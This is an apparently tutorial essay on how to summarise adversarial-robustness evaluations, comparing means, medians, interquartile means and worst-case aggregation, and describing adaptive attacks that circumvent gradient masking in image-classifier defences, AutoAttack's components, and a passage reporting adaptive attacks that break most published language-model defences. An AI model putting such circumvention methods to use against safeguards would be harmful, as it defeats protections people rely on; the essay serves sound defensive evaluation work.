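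Readers need to know which scores a median was taken over, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) is unusually careful to state this. It calculates a ratio for each pair of an original picture and its attacked version, then takes the median over the 110 to 200 pairs for each combination of architecture and attack. Three architectures and six attacks give 18 medians, and the paper reports the largest, 0.23. This shows that no combination has a median above 0.23, which is a stronger claim than saying that the median of all the pairs together is no higher than 0.23.

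### Three defences in reverse order

Torp and colleagues' results for model-inversion attacks contain a complete reversal. Three of the defences they tested, NegLS, RoLSS and Trap-MID, work by disrupting the gradients, the directions of change that the attacker follows to reconstruct a face. The scores below are recognition rates under PPA, the standard attack in this field, and lower rates mean more privacy. FaceScrub and CelebA are datasets of face photographs. The means and medians are calculated from the four published scores in each row.

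| Defence | FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ResNet-152 | CelebA, ResNet-18 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 0.160 | 0.649 | 0.340 | 0.667 | 0.454 | 0.495 |
| RoLSS | 0.474 | 0.858 | 0.046 | 0.506 | 0.471 | 0.490 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.735 | 0.330 | 0.442 | 0.477 | 0.422 |

NegLS is best and Trap-MID worst on the mean, but the median reverses them. Each defence has four scores, so its median is the average of the middle two and leaves out the best and worst. NegLS ranks first on the mean largely because of a single score of 0.160, and the median ignores how low that score is. The median for RoLSS isn't helped by its 0.046, which came from a model that had also lost much of its ordinary accuracy, or hurt by its 0.858. Trap-MID has no score as low as 0.160 or 0.046, but its middle two are 0.401 and 0.442, which give it the lowest median.

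The means are far too close to support a ranking. The best and worst differ by only 0.023, and adding 0.1 to any one of NegLS's four scores would move it from first place to last. A single score can plausibly vary by a good part of that 0.1. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports a success rate of 0.105 for the standard attack on a ResNet-152 with NegLS on FaceScrub, where the earlier paper reported 0.160. Putting the new figure into the table lowers the NegLS mean to 0.440 and leaves its median unchanged.

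The medians aren't much more reliable. Trap-MID leads by about 0.07, but NegLS and RoLSS differ by less than 0.005. The order changes again against IF-GMI, the other attack in the same table, where RoLSS comes first on both summaries, with a mean of 0.57 and a median of 0.62.

All of these rankings also come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the defences. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and step size, it did better on 25 of the 26 pairings of a ResNet-152 model with a dataset. On FaceScrub, the rate rose to 0.631 for RoLSS, 0.692 for NegLS and 0.873 for Trap-MID. NegLS had looked by far the most private of the three, but most of its lead arose because the original attack was poorly suited to it. Neither the mean nor the median of the original scores would have revealed this.

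### Dropping a quarter of the scores at each end

Researchers who train agents to play video games have argued about means and medians for longer than those who test defences. In the early 2010s, they began comparing agents across dozens of Atari games, each with its own scoring scale. Rescaling the scores helped, but outliers remained. In one comparison of five learning methods, one method looked much better than the others on average, entirely because of its score in one game, Zaxxon. The median removed this effect, and reporting the median over games became common.

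Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, thought the median had serious problems of its own. An agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without lowering the median, which also varied a great deal when researchers repeated the training. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games, then drew smaller groups of runs at random to see what a typical paper, with three or five runs, might have reported. Researchers using the median needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a true improvement of 25%, and 100 runs to detect one of 10%.

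The median of a few runs can also be consistently too high or too low. Suppose an agent always scores 9 in one game and 100 in another, and scores 0 or 20 with equal probability in a third. Its true average scores are 9, 10 and 100, so the median is 10. With only one run per game, the median is 9 if the agent scores 0 in the third game and 20 if it scores 20, which averages 14.5. For one algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the expected median from five runs differed from that from 100 runs by about a third of the algorithm's advantage over a rival.

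They recommended the interquartile mean instead. It is calculated by sorting the scores from every run on every game, dropping the lowest and highest quarters, and averaging the rest. It therefore drops more scores than an ordinary mean, which drops none, and fewer than a median, which drops all but the middle one or two. Its breakdown point is 25%, which gives it protection from outliers that the ordinary mean lacks. On the game James Bond, for example, two of the agents in the study scored more than 50 on a scale where an average human scores 1. Because the interquartile mean averages half of the runs, it varies less from one experiment to the next than the median does, and it falls sharply if an agent fails on nearly half of the games.

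This case for the interquartile mean is strong for games but much weaker for robust accuracies. No robust accuracy can reach 50 times the normal value, so the top quarter contains little that needs removing, while the bottom quarter may contain the results of the only attacks that work. In the invented table, a quarter of nine scores is 2.25, rounded down to two, so the calculation drops two scores at each end. Defence A is left with 5, 70, 72, 74 and 76, for an interquartile mean of 59.4%. Defence B is left with 50, 53, 55, 56 and 57, for 54.2%. Defence A again ranks higher, even though it fails against the strong attack.

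A larger set of attacks can make the summary even more misleading. If a tester runs five attacks in every setting and only one works, that attack's results make up a fifth of the table. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of results, so the successful attack has no influence on it.

The interquartile mean is easier to justify when it covers things that no attacker picks, such as training seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified versions of familiar games, uses it because a few unusually good runs can make the mean overstate an agent's typical performance. The modifications aren't attacks, so nobody is searching for the most harmful one. The paper first averages over the modified versions of each game, so that games with more versions don't count for more.

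*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the interquartile mean with a worst case. It tests agents that control simulated robots against three families of attack, called RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. For each attack, it takes the interquartile mean of the total reward per episode over 1,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, and then reports the lowest result across the three families. Two of its defences on the HalfCheetah robot show why taking the lowest result matters. Higher rewards are better, and the mean and median here are again calculated from the published results.

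| Defence | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 | 4,033 | 4,033 | 4,028 |
| RaC-Radial | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 | 4,306 | 4,510 | 3,728 |

RaC-Radial scores better than Radial on both the mean and the median, but an attacker free to choose among the three families would do more damage to RaC-Radial. So when the mean and median produce the same ranking, that is not evidence that the worst case will produce it too.

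The inner step can also hide how often a robot fails, since dropping the lowest quarter removes the 250 worst episodes out of 1,000. On another robot, Walker2d, RaC-Radial has an interquartile mean of 4,849 under the RS attack, with a standard deviation of 2,002. The robot would get about these numbers if it earned nothing in 22% of its episodes and 4,849 in the rest. The ordinary mean would then be about 3,780, but the interquartile mean would be the same as if the robot had never failed. The real episodes needn't follow this pattern, but a standard deviation that large means that many of them were far from 4,849.

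### Where a median is the better choice

When an attack on an image classifier doesn't limit the size of the change it can make, its result for each picture is a distance, the size of the smallest change that flips the label. If the attack fails on a picture, that distance is unknown, or infinite if no change of the permitted kind would work. A mean over all the pictures then has no usable value.

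Averaging only the successes can make a better attack look worse. Suppose an attack fools a model on five pictures, with distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and fails on two more. The mean over the five successes is 0.48. If the tester improves the attack so that it also succeeds on the last two pictures, with distances of 3.0 and 4.0, the mean rises to 1.34, as if the model had become harder to fool.

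The median avoids this problem. If the tester counts each failure as a distance larger than any success, the middle of the seven distances is 0.6, both before and after the improvement. Doctors use the same method when they report median survival in a trial before every patient has died. The method works if the attack succeeds on more than half of the pictures. Otherwise, the tester can report only that the median is above the largest distance the attack tried.

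The median distance is roughly the limit on the size of changes at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, if pictures the model already gets wrong count as distance zero. Like measured robust accuracy, the measured median is only an upper bound on the true value.

Two models with the same median distance can differ greatly at the limit that matters. One might withstand changes of up to 0.5 on every picture, while the other fails on 40% at 0.1. When the threat model fixes a limit, the tester should report robust accuracy at that limit. When it doesn't, a curve of robust accuracy against the size of the change is more informative than any single distance. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar curve for games, showing the share of runs that score above each level. That curve crosses one half at the median score, and the area under it is the mean if no score is negative.

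Medians also suit measures of how much work an attacker has to do. In side-channel analysis, an attacker recovers a device's secret key from physical measurements, called traces, such as its power consumption while it encrypts data. Modern versions train a neural network on a copy of the device, then use it to rank the possible values of each part of the key. More traces usually move the correct value up the ranking. In *On the Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis*, Wu, Perin and Picek (2022) repeated such attacks many times, summarised the rank of the correct value, and recorded how many traces were needed to bring that summary to zero, which is first place.

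Researchers in this field usually summarise results with the mean rank. In tests with randomly configured networks on one dataset, the number of traces was around 700 with the median and 2,000 with the mean. Wu and colleagues found that a few failed attacks caused the difference, and concluded that the median should replace the mean. They also recommended reporting the standard deviation, because the same network could do much better or worse after retraining.

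Part of the difference follows from the definitions. A rank can't go below zero, so the mean rank is zero only if every repetition of the attack ranks the correct value first. The median is zero if just over half of them do. The mean therefore reaches zero at the number of traces where the attacker always succeeds, and the median at the number where the attacker succeeds about half the time. A device isn't secure if an attacker can recover its key half the time with 700 traces, so the median is the more useful warning.

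The median makes the attack look stronger here because the outliers in the side-channel experiments are failed attacks, whereas it made the attack on defence A look weaker because the outliers in A's scores are successful ones. The median doesn't hide widespread failure, though. On a harder dataset, 74% of one group of randomly configured networks never reached zero within 5,000 traces, and no summary could have made that group look effective.

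Wu and colleagues considered the objection that a security evaluation should use the summary that gives the worst results. They replied that choosing the summary that makes attacks look weakest would defeat the purpose of testing with the most powerful attack available. Their reply is partly right, since the worst case for a defender is an attack that needs few traces, but the median doesn't measure that case. If an attacker has access to many similar devices and needs to break only one, the relevant figure is the number of traces at which perhaps one attack in ten succeeds, which can be well below the median.

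## Making the attacks strong enough to compare

Suppose the tester in the invented example adds a fourth attack, a near-copy of weak attack one. Against this attack, defence A has robust accuracies of 79%, 77% and 75% in the three settings, and defence B has 59%, 57% and 55%. A's mean rises from 51.3% to 57.8% and B's from 53.7% to 54.5%, so A overtakes B although neither defence has changed.

Only the weights have changed, with the strong attack now supplying a quarter of the cells instead of a third. If the weak attacks share the remaining weight equally, A has the higher mean whenever the strong attack's share is below about 30%. If the tester had copied the strong attack instead, B's mean would have been about 13 points higher than A's. The medians also rise, from 72% to 74.5% for A and from 55% to 55.5% for B.

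A plain mean over attacks is therefore a mean over kinds of attack, weighted by how many versions of each kind were run. Readers can't see these weights unless they know which attacks resemble each other.

### Weak attacks mostly measure clean accuracy

The same thing happens with real scores. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested eight models on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changing each colour value by at most 8/255. One of the models, ADP, is a group of networks whose training encourages them to give different predictions. Another, Convex, is a network trained for robustness that can be proved mathematically. The figures below are calculated from their published robust accuracies.

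| Attacks included | ADP | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| Four white-box attacks (mean) | 28.4% | 34.7% |
| The same four and four transfer attacks (mean) | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| All of these and three attacks that use only the model's output scores (mean) | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| Lowest of the eleven | 2.4% | 32.9% |

Convex leads when the average covers only the white-box attacks, ADP leads when the transfer attacks are added, and Convex leads again when the last three attacks are included. Adding the transfer attacks helps ADP because its clean accuracy is 94.1%, against 66.3% for Convex. A weak attack leaves most of a model's clean accuracy intact, so each weak attack in the average brings it closer to a comparison of clean accuracies.

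This kind of padding doesn't affect the lowest score, but that score is useful only if at least one of the attacks is strong. Under the one-step attack FGSM, ADP and a model with PGD-based adversarial training both scored 56.0%, so a tester who ran only FGSM would have reported a tie whichever summary they used. Under BIM, which takes many small steps, ADP scored 12.2% and the adversarially trained model 48.3%.

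### Attacking the defended model

To avoid this, a tester should first run every attack against the defended model itself, which DEEPSEC's developers didn't do. Transfer results from Dong and colleagues show how misleading it can be to attack a different model instead. For most of the models, they made the altered pictures by attacking a separate, adversarially trained network. An undefended network then kept between 70.3% and 73.3% accuracy, and the one with PGD-based training kept between 70.0% and 71.3%. The undefended network scored slightly higher under all four transfer attacks, yet its accuracy fell to 0.0% when BIM used that network's own gradients.

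Part of the reason is that altered pictures transfer poorly from a robust network to an ordinary one, although they transfer well between robust networks, as Croce and colleagues found in *RobustBench*.

Using the defended model's own gradients may still not be enough, because some defences make the gradients useless without removing the harmful changes. Researchers call this gradient masking. The tester then has to work out what is blocking the attack and design a way around it.

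Many researchers have tried to adapt their attacks to the defence being tested but stopped too soon. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences using only well-known techniques.

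One of these defences keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture then make the output jump, so the gradient at a single point is a poor guide. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 small changes, and robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Another defence used an unusual loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. When Tramèr and colleagues used that function in their attack, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

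Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how many published defences would fail. It does show that a paper calling its attack "adaptive" is weak evidence that the attack is strong. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Comparing eight defences in a table takes eight separate efforts to break them, and the amount of effort put into each affects its score. Researchers also have less reason to try hard against their own defence than against everyone else's.

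### From 62% to 11%

A later case shows how much each stage of adaptation can contribute. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere makes copies of a picture at several resolutions, adds random noise, and uses a rule called CrossMax to combine the predictions of several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked it with a limit of 8/255 in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. In the table, each row after PGD adds a change to the attack in the row above.

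| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Make the pictures on a copy that uses a plain mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Use more steps and another loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so each could easily be off by several points, but a drop of 50 points is far too large to be chance. The biggest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack that, unlike DEEPSEC's, started from a copy of the defence with only the gradient-masking part removed.

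A simple test could have exposed the weakness of the original evaluation. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have a harmful change within the limit, then checks whether the attack finds it. The original attack passed only 60% of the time.

Attackers make mistakes too. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in a row and measured each attack's limit from the previous attack's output rather than from the original image, so the total change could be up to ten times larger than permitted. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them against the originals with a separate program.

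Defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks and reached success rates above 90% against most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

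We can't rank the twelve defences from these results. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and chose a suitable attack for each, and they warn that the scores aren't necessarily comparable. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. A defence that makes attacks ten times more expensive could still help a company whose attackers have little money.

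### Equal budgets

Attacks get stronger with more computing time, so a fair comparison gives them the same amount against every defence. The usual unit is the query, which is one pass through the model, either forwards to get its answer or backwards to get gradients. Counting steps isn't enough because, as *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out, a step takes two queries in some attacks and many more in attacks that restart or tune themselves as they go.

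The tester should give an attack the same query limit on every model, even if it uses far fewer queries on some. AutoAttack stops on a picture as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. In tests by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, it used an average of 192 queries per picture on a model with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on a model with 67.8%. The comparison is still fair, because AutoAttack would have used fewer queries on the second model if that model had been easier to fool.

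### More freedom should never help the defender

Measured robust accuracy that rises with a larger perturbation limit, as in DEEPSEC's MNIST results, is a sign of a faulty attack. So is accuracy that rises when the attacker gets more queries.

The check can also work with a single number. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 had a reported robust accuracy of nearly 40% when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.5. A change that large can turn any picture solid grey, so the true figure can't be much better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 5% with a limit of 0.031.

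An attacker who can see a model's gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so if a black-box attack beats the white-box attacks, the white-box attacks may be too weak. AutoAttack now prints a warning if its black-box component lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% after the white-box ones have finished.

The same logic can save work, because further queries can only lower a defence's measured robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues compared one defence after 4,000 queries with another after 12,000. The first already had lower robust accuracy at every size of change, so they could reject it without running the other 8,000 queries. An attack with few queries can show that a defence is worse than a thoroughly tested rival, but not that it's better.

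### AutoAttack as a minimum standard

The last check is to compare the results with those of a standard set of attacks. For image classifiers, this is usually AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and is designed to need no tuning (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*).

The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps twice as large as the permitted change. At set points, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. The loss is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the right label a lower probability.

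A defence can make attacks that use cross-entropy fail, even by accident, if it makes the model extremely confident. The probability of the right label then rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. For one published model, Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the model's predicted labels.

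The second component uses the same search with a loss function that such scaling can't affect. Let *z_y* be the model's score for the right label, *z*₍₁₎ its highest score and *z*₍₃₎ its third highest. The loss, called the difference of logits ratio, is

DLR = −(*z_y* − highest score for a wrong label) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎)

If the right label scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or −1/3. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the loss. It becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

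The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. The four are unlikely to fail for the same reason, so if a defence disrupts only one of them, another will probably break it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences rather than the ultimate attack. According to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), it often takes longer to run than the model took to train. That paper proposes a single attack with a new loss function, which needs less computation and beat earlier single attacks on highly ranked models for three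 datasets.

### Where the standard test fails

*RobustBench* restricts which models can enter because AutoAttack works better on some defences than on others. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. Ensemble Everything Everywhere adds random noise, which breaks the second rule, so its score of 61.8% under AutoAttack is unreliable.

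The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 has one column for the AutoAttack result and another for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found, and it ranks models by the second. Three entries on the leaderboard in April 2026 show why both columns are necessary. Each adds a component to another model on the leaderboard.

| Added component | Original model, lowest known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
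|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three models do worse than the originals under the stronger attacks, although the added components appear to make them more robust when AutoAttack is used alone. For MeanSparse, the attackers replaced the component's unhelpful gradient with an approximation. For the Neural ODE block, they used the original model to make altered images, then tested those images on the model with the block. The first entry ranks second on the leaderboard and the third ranks sixteenth, but they would rank first and fifth on AutoAttack alone.

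The first two original models were tested only with AutoAttack, and a determined attacker might lower their scores too, so the 0.6-point loss in the first row is uncertain. But there is no longer any good evidence that these components help.

### Measuring how good an attack is

AutoAttack gives a robust accuracy but doesn't show how much better another attack could have done. *AttackBench* provides a score for this. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with equal query budgets and recorded the smallest change each found for each picture. The smallest change any of them found is the best-known result for that picture.

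They then plotted robust accuracy against the permitted size of change, once for the attack they were scoring and once for the best-known results. A stronger attack has a lower curve and therefore a smaller area beneath it. The score, called local optimality, is

(*ρ* · *ε₀* − area under the attack's curve) / (*ρ* · *ε₀* − area under the best-known curve)

where *ρ* is the model's clean accuracy and *ε₀* is the smallest limit at which the best-known results leave no picture correctly labelled. An attack that never succeeds within *ε₀* scores 0, and one that always matches the best-known result scores 1.

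Suppose a model labels four pictures correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then *ρ* is 1 and *ε₀* is 4. Suppose also that the attack being scored needs changes of 1, 3, 3 and 5. The area under its curve is the mean of these sizes, with the 5 counted as 4 because the curve stops at *ε₀*. This area is 2.75, and the area for the smallest known changes is 2.5, so the score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or about 0.83.

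Near-copies of an attack barely affect this score, because only the best result for each picture counts. However, the best-known result is only as good as the attacks in the collection. A score of 1 means only that no other attack in the collection did better, and adding a new attack can lower the scores of all the others.

The scores also reveal faulty software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report that the improved PGD used in AutoAttack had an average score of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function often cause such gaps. DEEPSEC's weak implementations were the same kind of problem, and readers can't rule it out from an attack's name in a column heading.

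In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this approach to groups of attacks. They call the best curve known for a model the attack frontier, and they choose a group of attacks that gets as close to it as possible within a fixed number of queries. At each stage, their program adds the attack, or the extra time for an attack, that improves the result most per query.

They also used the frontier to check AutoAttack. On the 13 models they had set aside for testing, it scored at least 98.2% with a limit on the change to each colour value, but as low as 93.7% with a limit on the change's Euclidean length. At the usual limits, their own attacks with 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average for Euclidean length, but by 0.2 points less for colour values. AutoAttack is therefore still hard to beat under a colour-value limit, which is the test researchers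 run most often.

All the attacks in the collection rely on gradients, so a defence that masks gradients could defeat them all. The frontier would then be far too high, and an attack could score close to 100% while missing most of the harmful changes.

### One limit or a whole curve

Even a perfect attack gives an incomplete comparison if the tester uses only one limit on the size of the change. Dong and colleagues compared PGD-based adversarial training with a related method, TRADES. Under white-box attacks, TRADES had higher robust accuracy when each colour value could change by 0.05, but lower when it could change by 0.15. At the standard limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under BIM. It also led on the median size of the smallest harmful change, by 0.037 to 0.030. A reader could not predict the reversal at 0.15 from either of these results.

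A whole ranking of defences can change with the size of perturbation allowed. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten limits on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, with limits on the change to colour values, all ten models moved by at least two places. Only one pair of those ten changed order above the standard limit, so most of the movement must happen at smaller limits, where differences in clean accuracy matter more.

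To get a single ranking, they divide the area under each defence's curve by the area under a "defence frontier", which uses the most robust model for each picture. They call the result the Defense Optimality Index. It avoids choosing a limit, but implicitly weights all limits equally, up to the largest change that any of the models can withstand. This is because the area under a defence's curve is the mean size of the smallest change that fools it. If the threat model allows only changes of up to 8/255, a defence can still raise its index by resisting larger ones.

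The curve is a better summary than the index because readers can look up the size of change that matters to them. Even when the threat model fixes the limit, the curve helps readers check how fragile the ranking is at that limit.

The type of limit matters even more than its size. One CIFAR-10 defence ranks first for changes to colour values but between 13th and 16th of 20 for the three other types of change. An average across the four types would mix threat models, as DEEPSEC's averages did.

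### Rating an attack by what it does to a baseline

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, November 2026) instead proposes a graph with the strength of each attack on the horizontal axis. The paper studies programs that generate artificial scenes from between 13 and 69 numbers, which set features such as the lighting and the position of furniture. The attacker searches for the scene on which a vision model makes its largest error. An attack is one search method with one query budget, and its strength is the largest error it finds in a baseline model with ordinary training.

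Nugent and Deng then plotted the worst error in each of the other models against the strength of the attack that found it. On three of the four tasks, the training methods looked similar under weak attacks and differed only under strong ones. They summarised each method by the slope of a straight line through the origin. The baseline has a slope of 1 by definition. Their own method, Simple-PAT, had average slopes between 0.08 and 0.45 on the four tasks, while two existing methods that focus on difficult examples had slopes between 0.70 and 1.02.

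If *xᵢ* is the strength of attack *i* and *yᵢ* is the error it finds in the model being tested, the slope is

slope = Σᵢ *xᵢyᵢ* / Σᵢ *xᵢ*²

Each attack's influence depends on the square of its strength, so near-copies of weak attacks have little effect. Suppose the three attacks in the invented example cause error rates of 30%, 40% and 100% in an undefended baseline. Averaged over the three settings, defence A's error rates are 22%, 28% and 96%, which gives a slope of 0.91. Defence B's are 42%, 45% and 52%, which gives a slope of 0.66. If the near-copy causes an error rate of 31% in the baseline, adding it changes the slopes to 0.90 and 0.71. B stays ahead with the lower slope, although adding the same attack put A ahead on the mean.

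A straight line can still miss a sudden failure. On one of the two chair-finding tasks, Simple-PAT's worst error rose sharply once the attacks were strong enough to cause a baseline error above 4. Nugent and Deng describe the defence as "broken" by these attacks, although its final error was still lower than the other methods'. The ratings also depend on the baseline. The best attack settings differ between defences, so an attack that barely affects the baseline may be the most dangerous for the defence being tested.

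## Combining the attacks within each setting

Running several strong attacks on a defence gives the tester one robust accuracy per attack in each setting, and these have to be combined before comparing defences. In the invented example, a sensible attacker would always use the strong attack. Keeping only the worst result in each setting leaves defence A with 5%, 4% and 3%, and defence B with 50%, 48% and 46%. The mean and median are now both 4% for A and 48% for B. They disagreed earlier only because they covered the attacks as well as the settings.

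The tester should find the worst attack in each setting before averaging over settings. Suppose one attack leaves 20% robust accuracy in setting 1 and 60% in setting 2, while another leaves 60% and 20%. An attacker who knows the setting can choose the stronger attack and reduce robust accuracy to 20% in both. If the tester averages each attack over the settings first, both attacks score 40%, which is the right figure only for an attacker who must choose one attack without knowing the setting.

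### From a random attacker to one who tries everything

Taking the lowest score is one of several ways to combine scores across attacks, and each suits a different kind of attacker. Suppose a tester runs *m* attacks on the same *n* inputs in one setting. Let *cᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model labels input *j* correctly under attack *i*, and 0 otherwise. The robust accuracy under attack *i* is *sᵢ* = (1/*n*) · Σⱼ *cᵢⱼ*. Let *s*₍₁₎ be the lowest robust accuracy, *s*₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on.

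The table starts with the combination that assumes the least of the attacker. The last column applies each formula to the five robust accuracies from an earlier example (70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 10%).

| Combination | Formula | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (1/*m*) · Σᵢ *sᵢ* | Picks an attack at random | 52% |
| Mean weighted towards strong attacks | Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *s*₍ᵢ₎, where the weights shrink as *i* grows and add up to 1 | Usually picks a strong attack | 25.5%, with weights proportional to 1/*i*² |
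| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | (1/*k*) · (*s*₍₁₎ + … + *s*₍ₖ₎) | Picks at random among the *k* strongest attacks | 32.5%, with *k* = 2 |
| Worst single attack | minᵢ *sᵢ* | Uses the strongest attack on every input | 10% |
| Per-input worst case | (1/*n*) · Σⱼ minᵢ *cᵢⱼ* | Tries every attack on each input and keeps whichever works | Between 0% and 10% |

CVaR is the average over the worst *k* of the *m* attacks, where *k* is a stated fraction α of *m*. It equals the plain mean when α = 100% and the result for the worst single attack when *k* = 1, so it can fall on either side of the weighted mean.

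The five scores don't determine the per-input worst case, because it depends on which inputs each attack succeeds on. Suppose one attack fools a model on pictures 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on pictures 4 to 7. Each attack leaves 60% robust accuracy, but together they fool the model on seven pictures, leaving 30%.

The per-input worst case is never better for the defender than the worst single attack:

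For every attack *i* and input *j*, minₖ *cₖⱼ* ≤ *cᵢⱼ*, because a minimum can't exceed any of the values it is taken over. Averaging both sides over the inputs shows that the per-input worst case is at most *sᵢ* for every attack *i*, including the one with the lowest *sᵢ*.

Per-input worst-case accuracy counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. It equals accuracy under the strongest single attack only when that attack fools the model on every input where any other attack does. The two figures are often close for image classifiers, since one strong attack finds most of the changes that fool the model. AutoAttack reports the per-input figure.

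An attacker with a copy of the model can try every attack on a picture and submit only the version that works. The per-input worst case is the right figure for this attacker, and so for most white-box threat models. The worst single attack is a better measure for a fraudster who has one chance to submit an altered document and must choose an attack without testing it first.

### Weights that favour strong attacks

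The weights in the example come from a benchmark called GRB, which Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*. It tests models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. In one of its two scenarios, the attacker adds malicious nodes to the graph without changing the existing ones. GRB sorts a defence's accuracies from lowest to highest and calculates

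weighted accuracy = Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *s*₍ᵢ₎, where *wᵢ* = (1/*i*²) / Σⱼ (1/*j*²)

With five attacks, the weights are about 68%, 17%, 8%, 4% and 3%. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the strongest attack always has at least 61% of the weight. This limits the effect of padding the test with weak attacks. In the example, adding five attacks that each leave 90% robust accuracy raised the plain mean by 19 points, but it raises the weighted mean by only 3.6 points, from 25.5% to 29.1%.

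GRB's published leaderboard for a graph of about 660,000 nodes covers ten models, some defended and some ordinary, under five attacks and with no attack. The table shows the top six. AT stands for adversarial training and LN for layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Plain mean | Weighted accuracy |
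|---|---|---|---|
| GAT+AT | 67.69% | 67.90% | 67.7% |
| R-GCN+AT | 63.62% | 64.87% | 64.0% |
| SGCN+LN | 62.20% | 65.02% | 63.2% |
| R-GCN | 61.99% | 64.41% | 62.8% |
| GCN+LN | 60.38% | 65.12% | 62.2% |
| GAT+LN | 59.69% | 65.45% | 61.6% |

GAT+LN ranks second on the plain mean but sixth on weighted accuracy. Its plain mean is high partly because it scores 68.47% in the row with no attack. That row has a sixth of the weight in the plain mean but less than 2% in weighted accuracy.

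Weighted accuracy ranks all ten models in the same order as accuracy under the strongest attack, so the weights add little here. The order is also uncertain, because when Zheng and colleagues ran the strongest attack ten times, the accuracies of GCN+LN and GAT+LN varied by about 1.5 points either way, twice the gap between them. GRB's attackers also don't know which model or defence they face, so an adaptive attack might lower all the scores.

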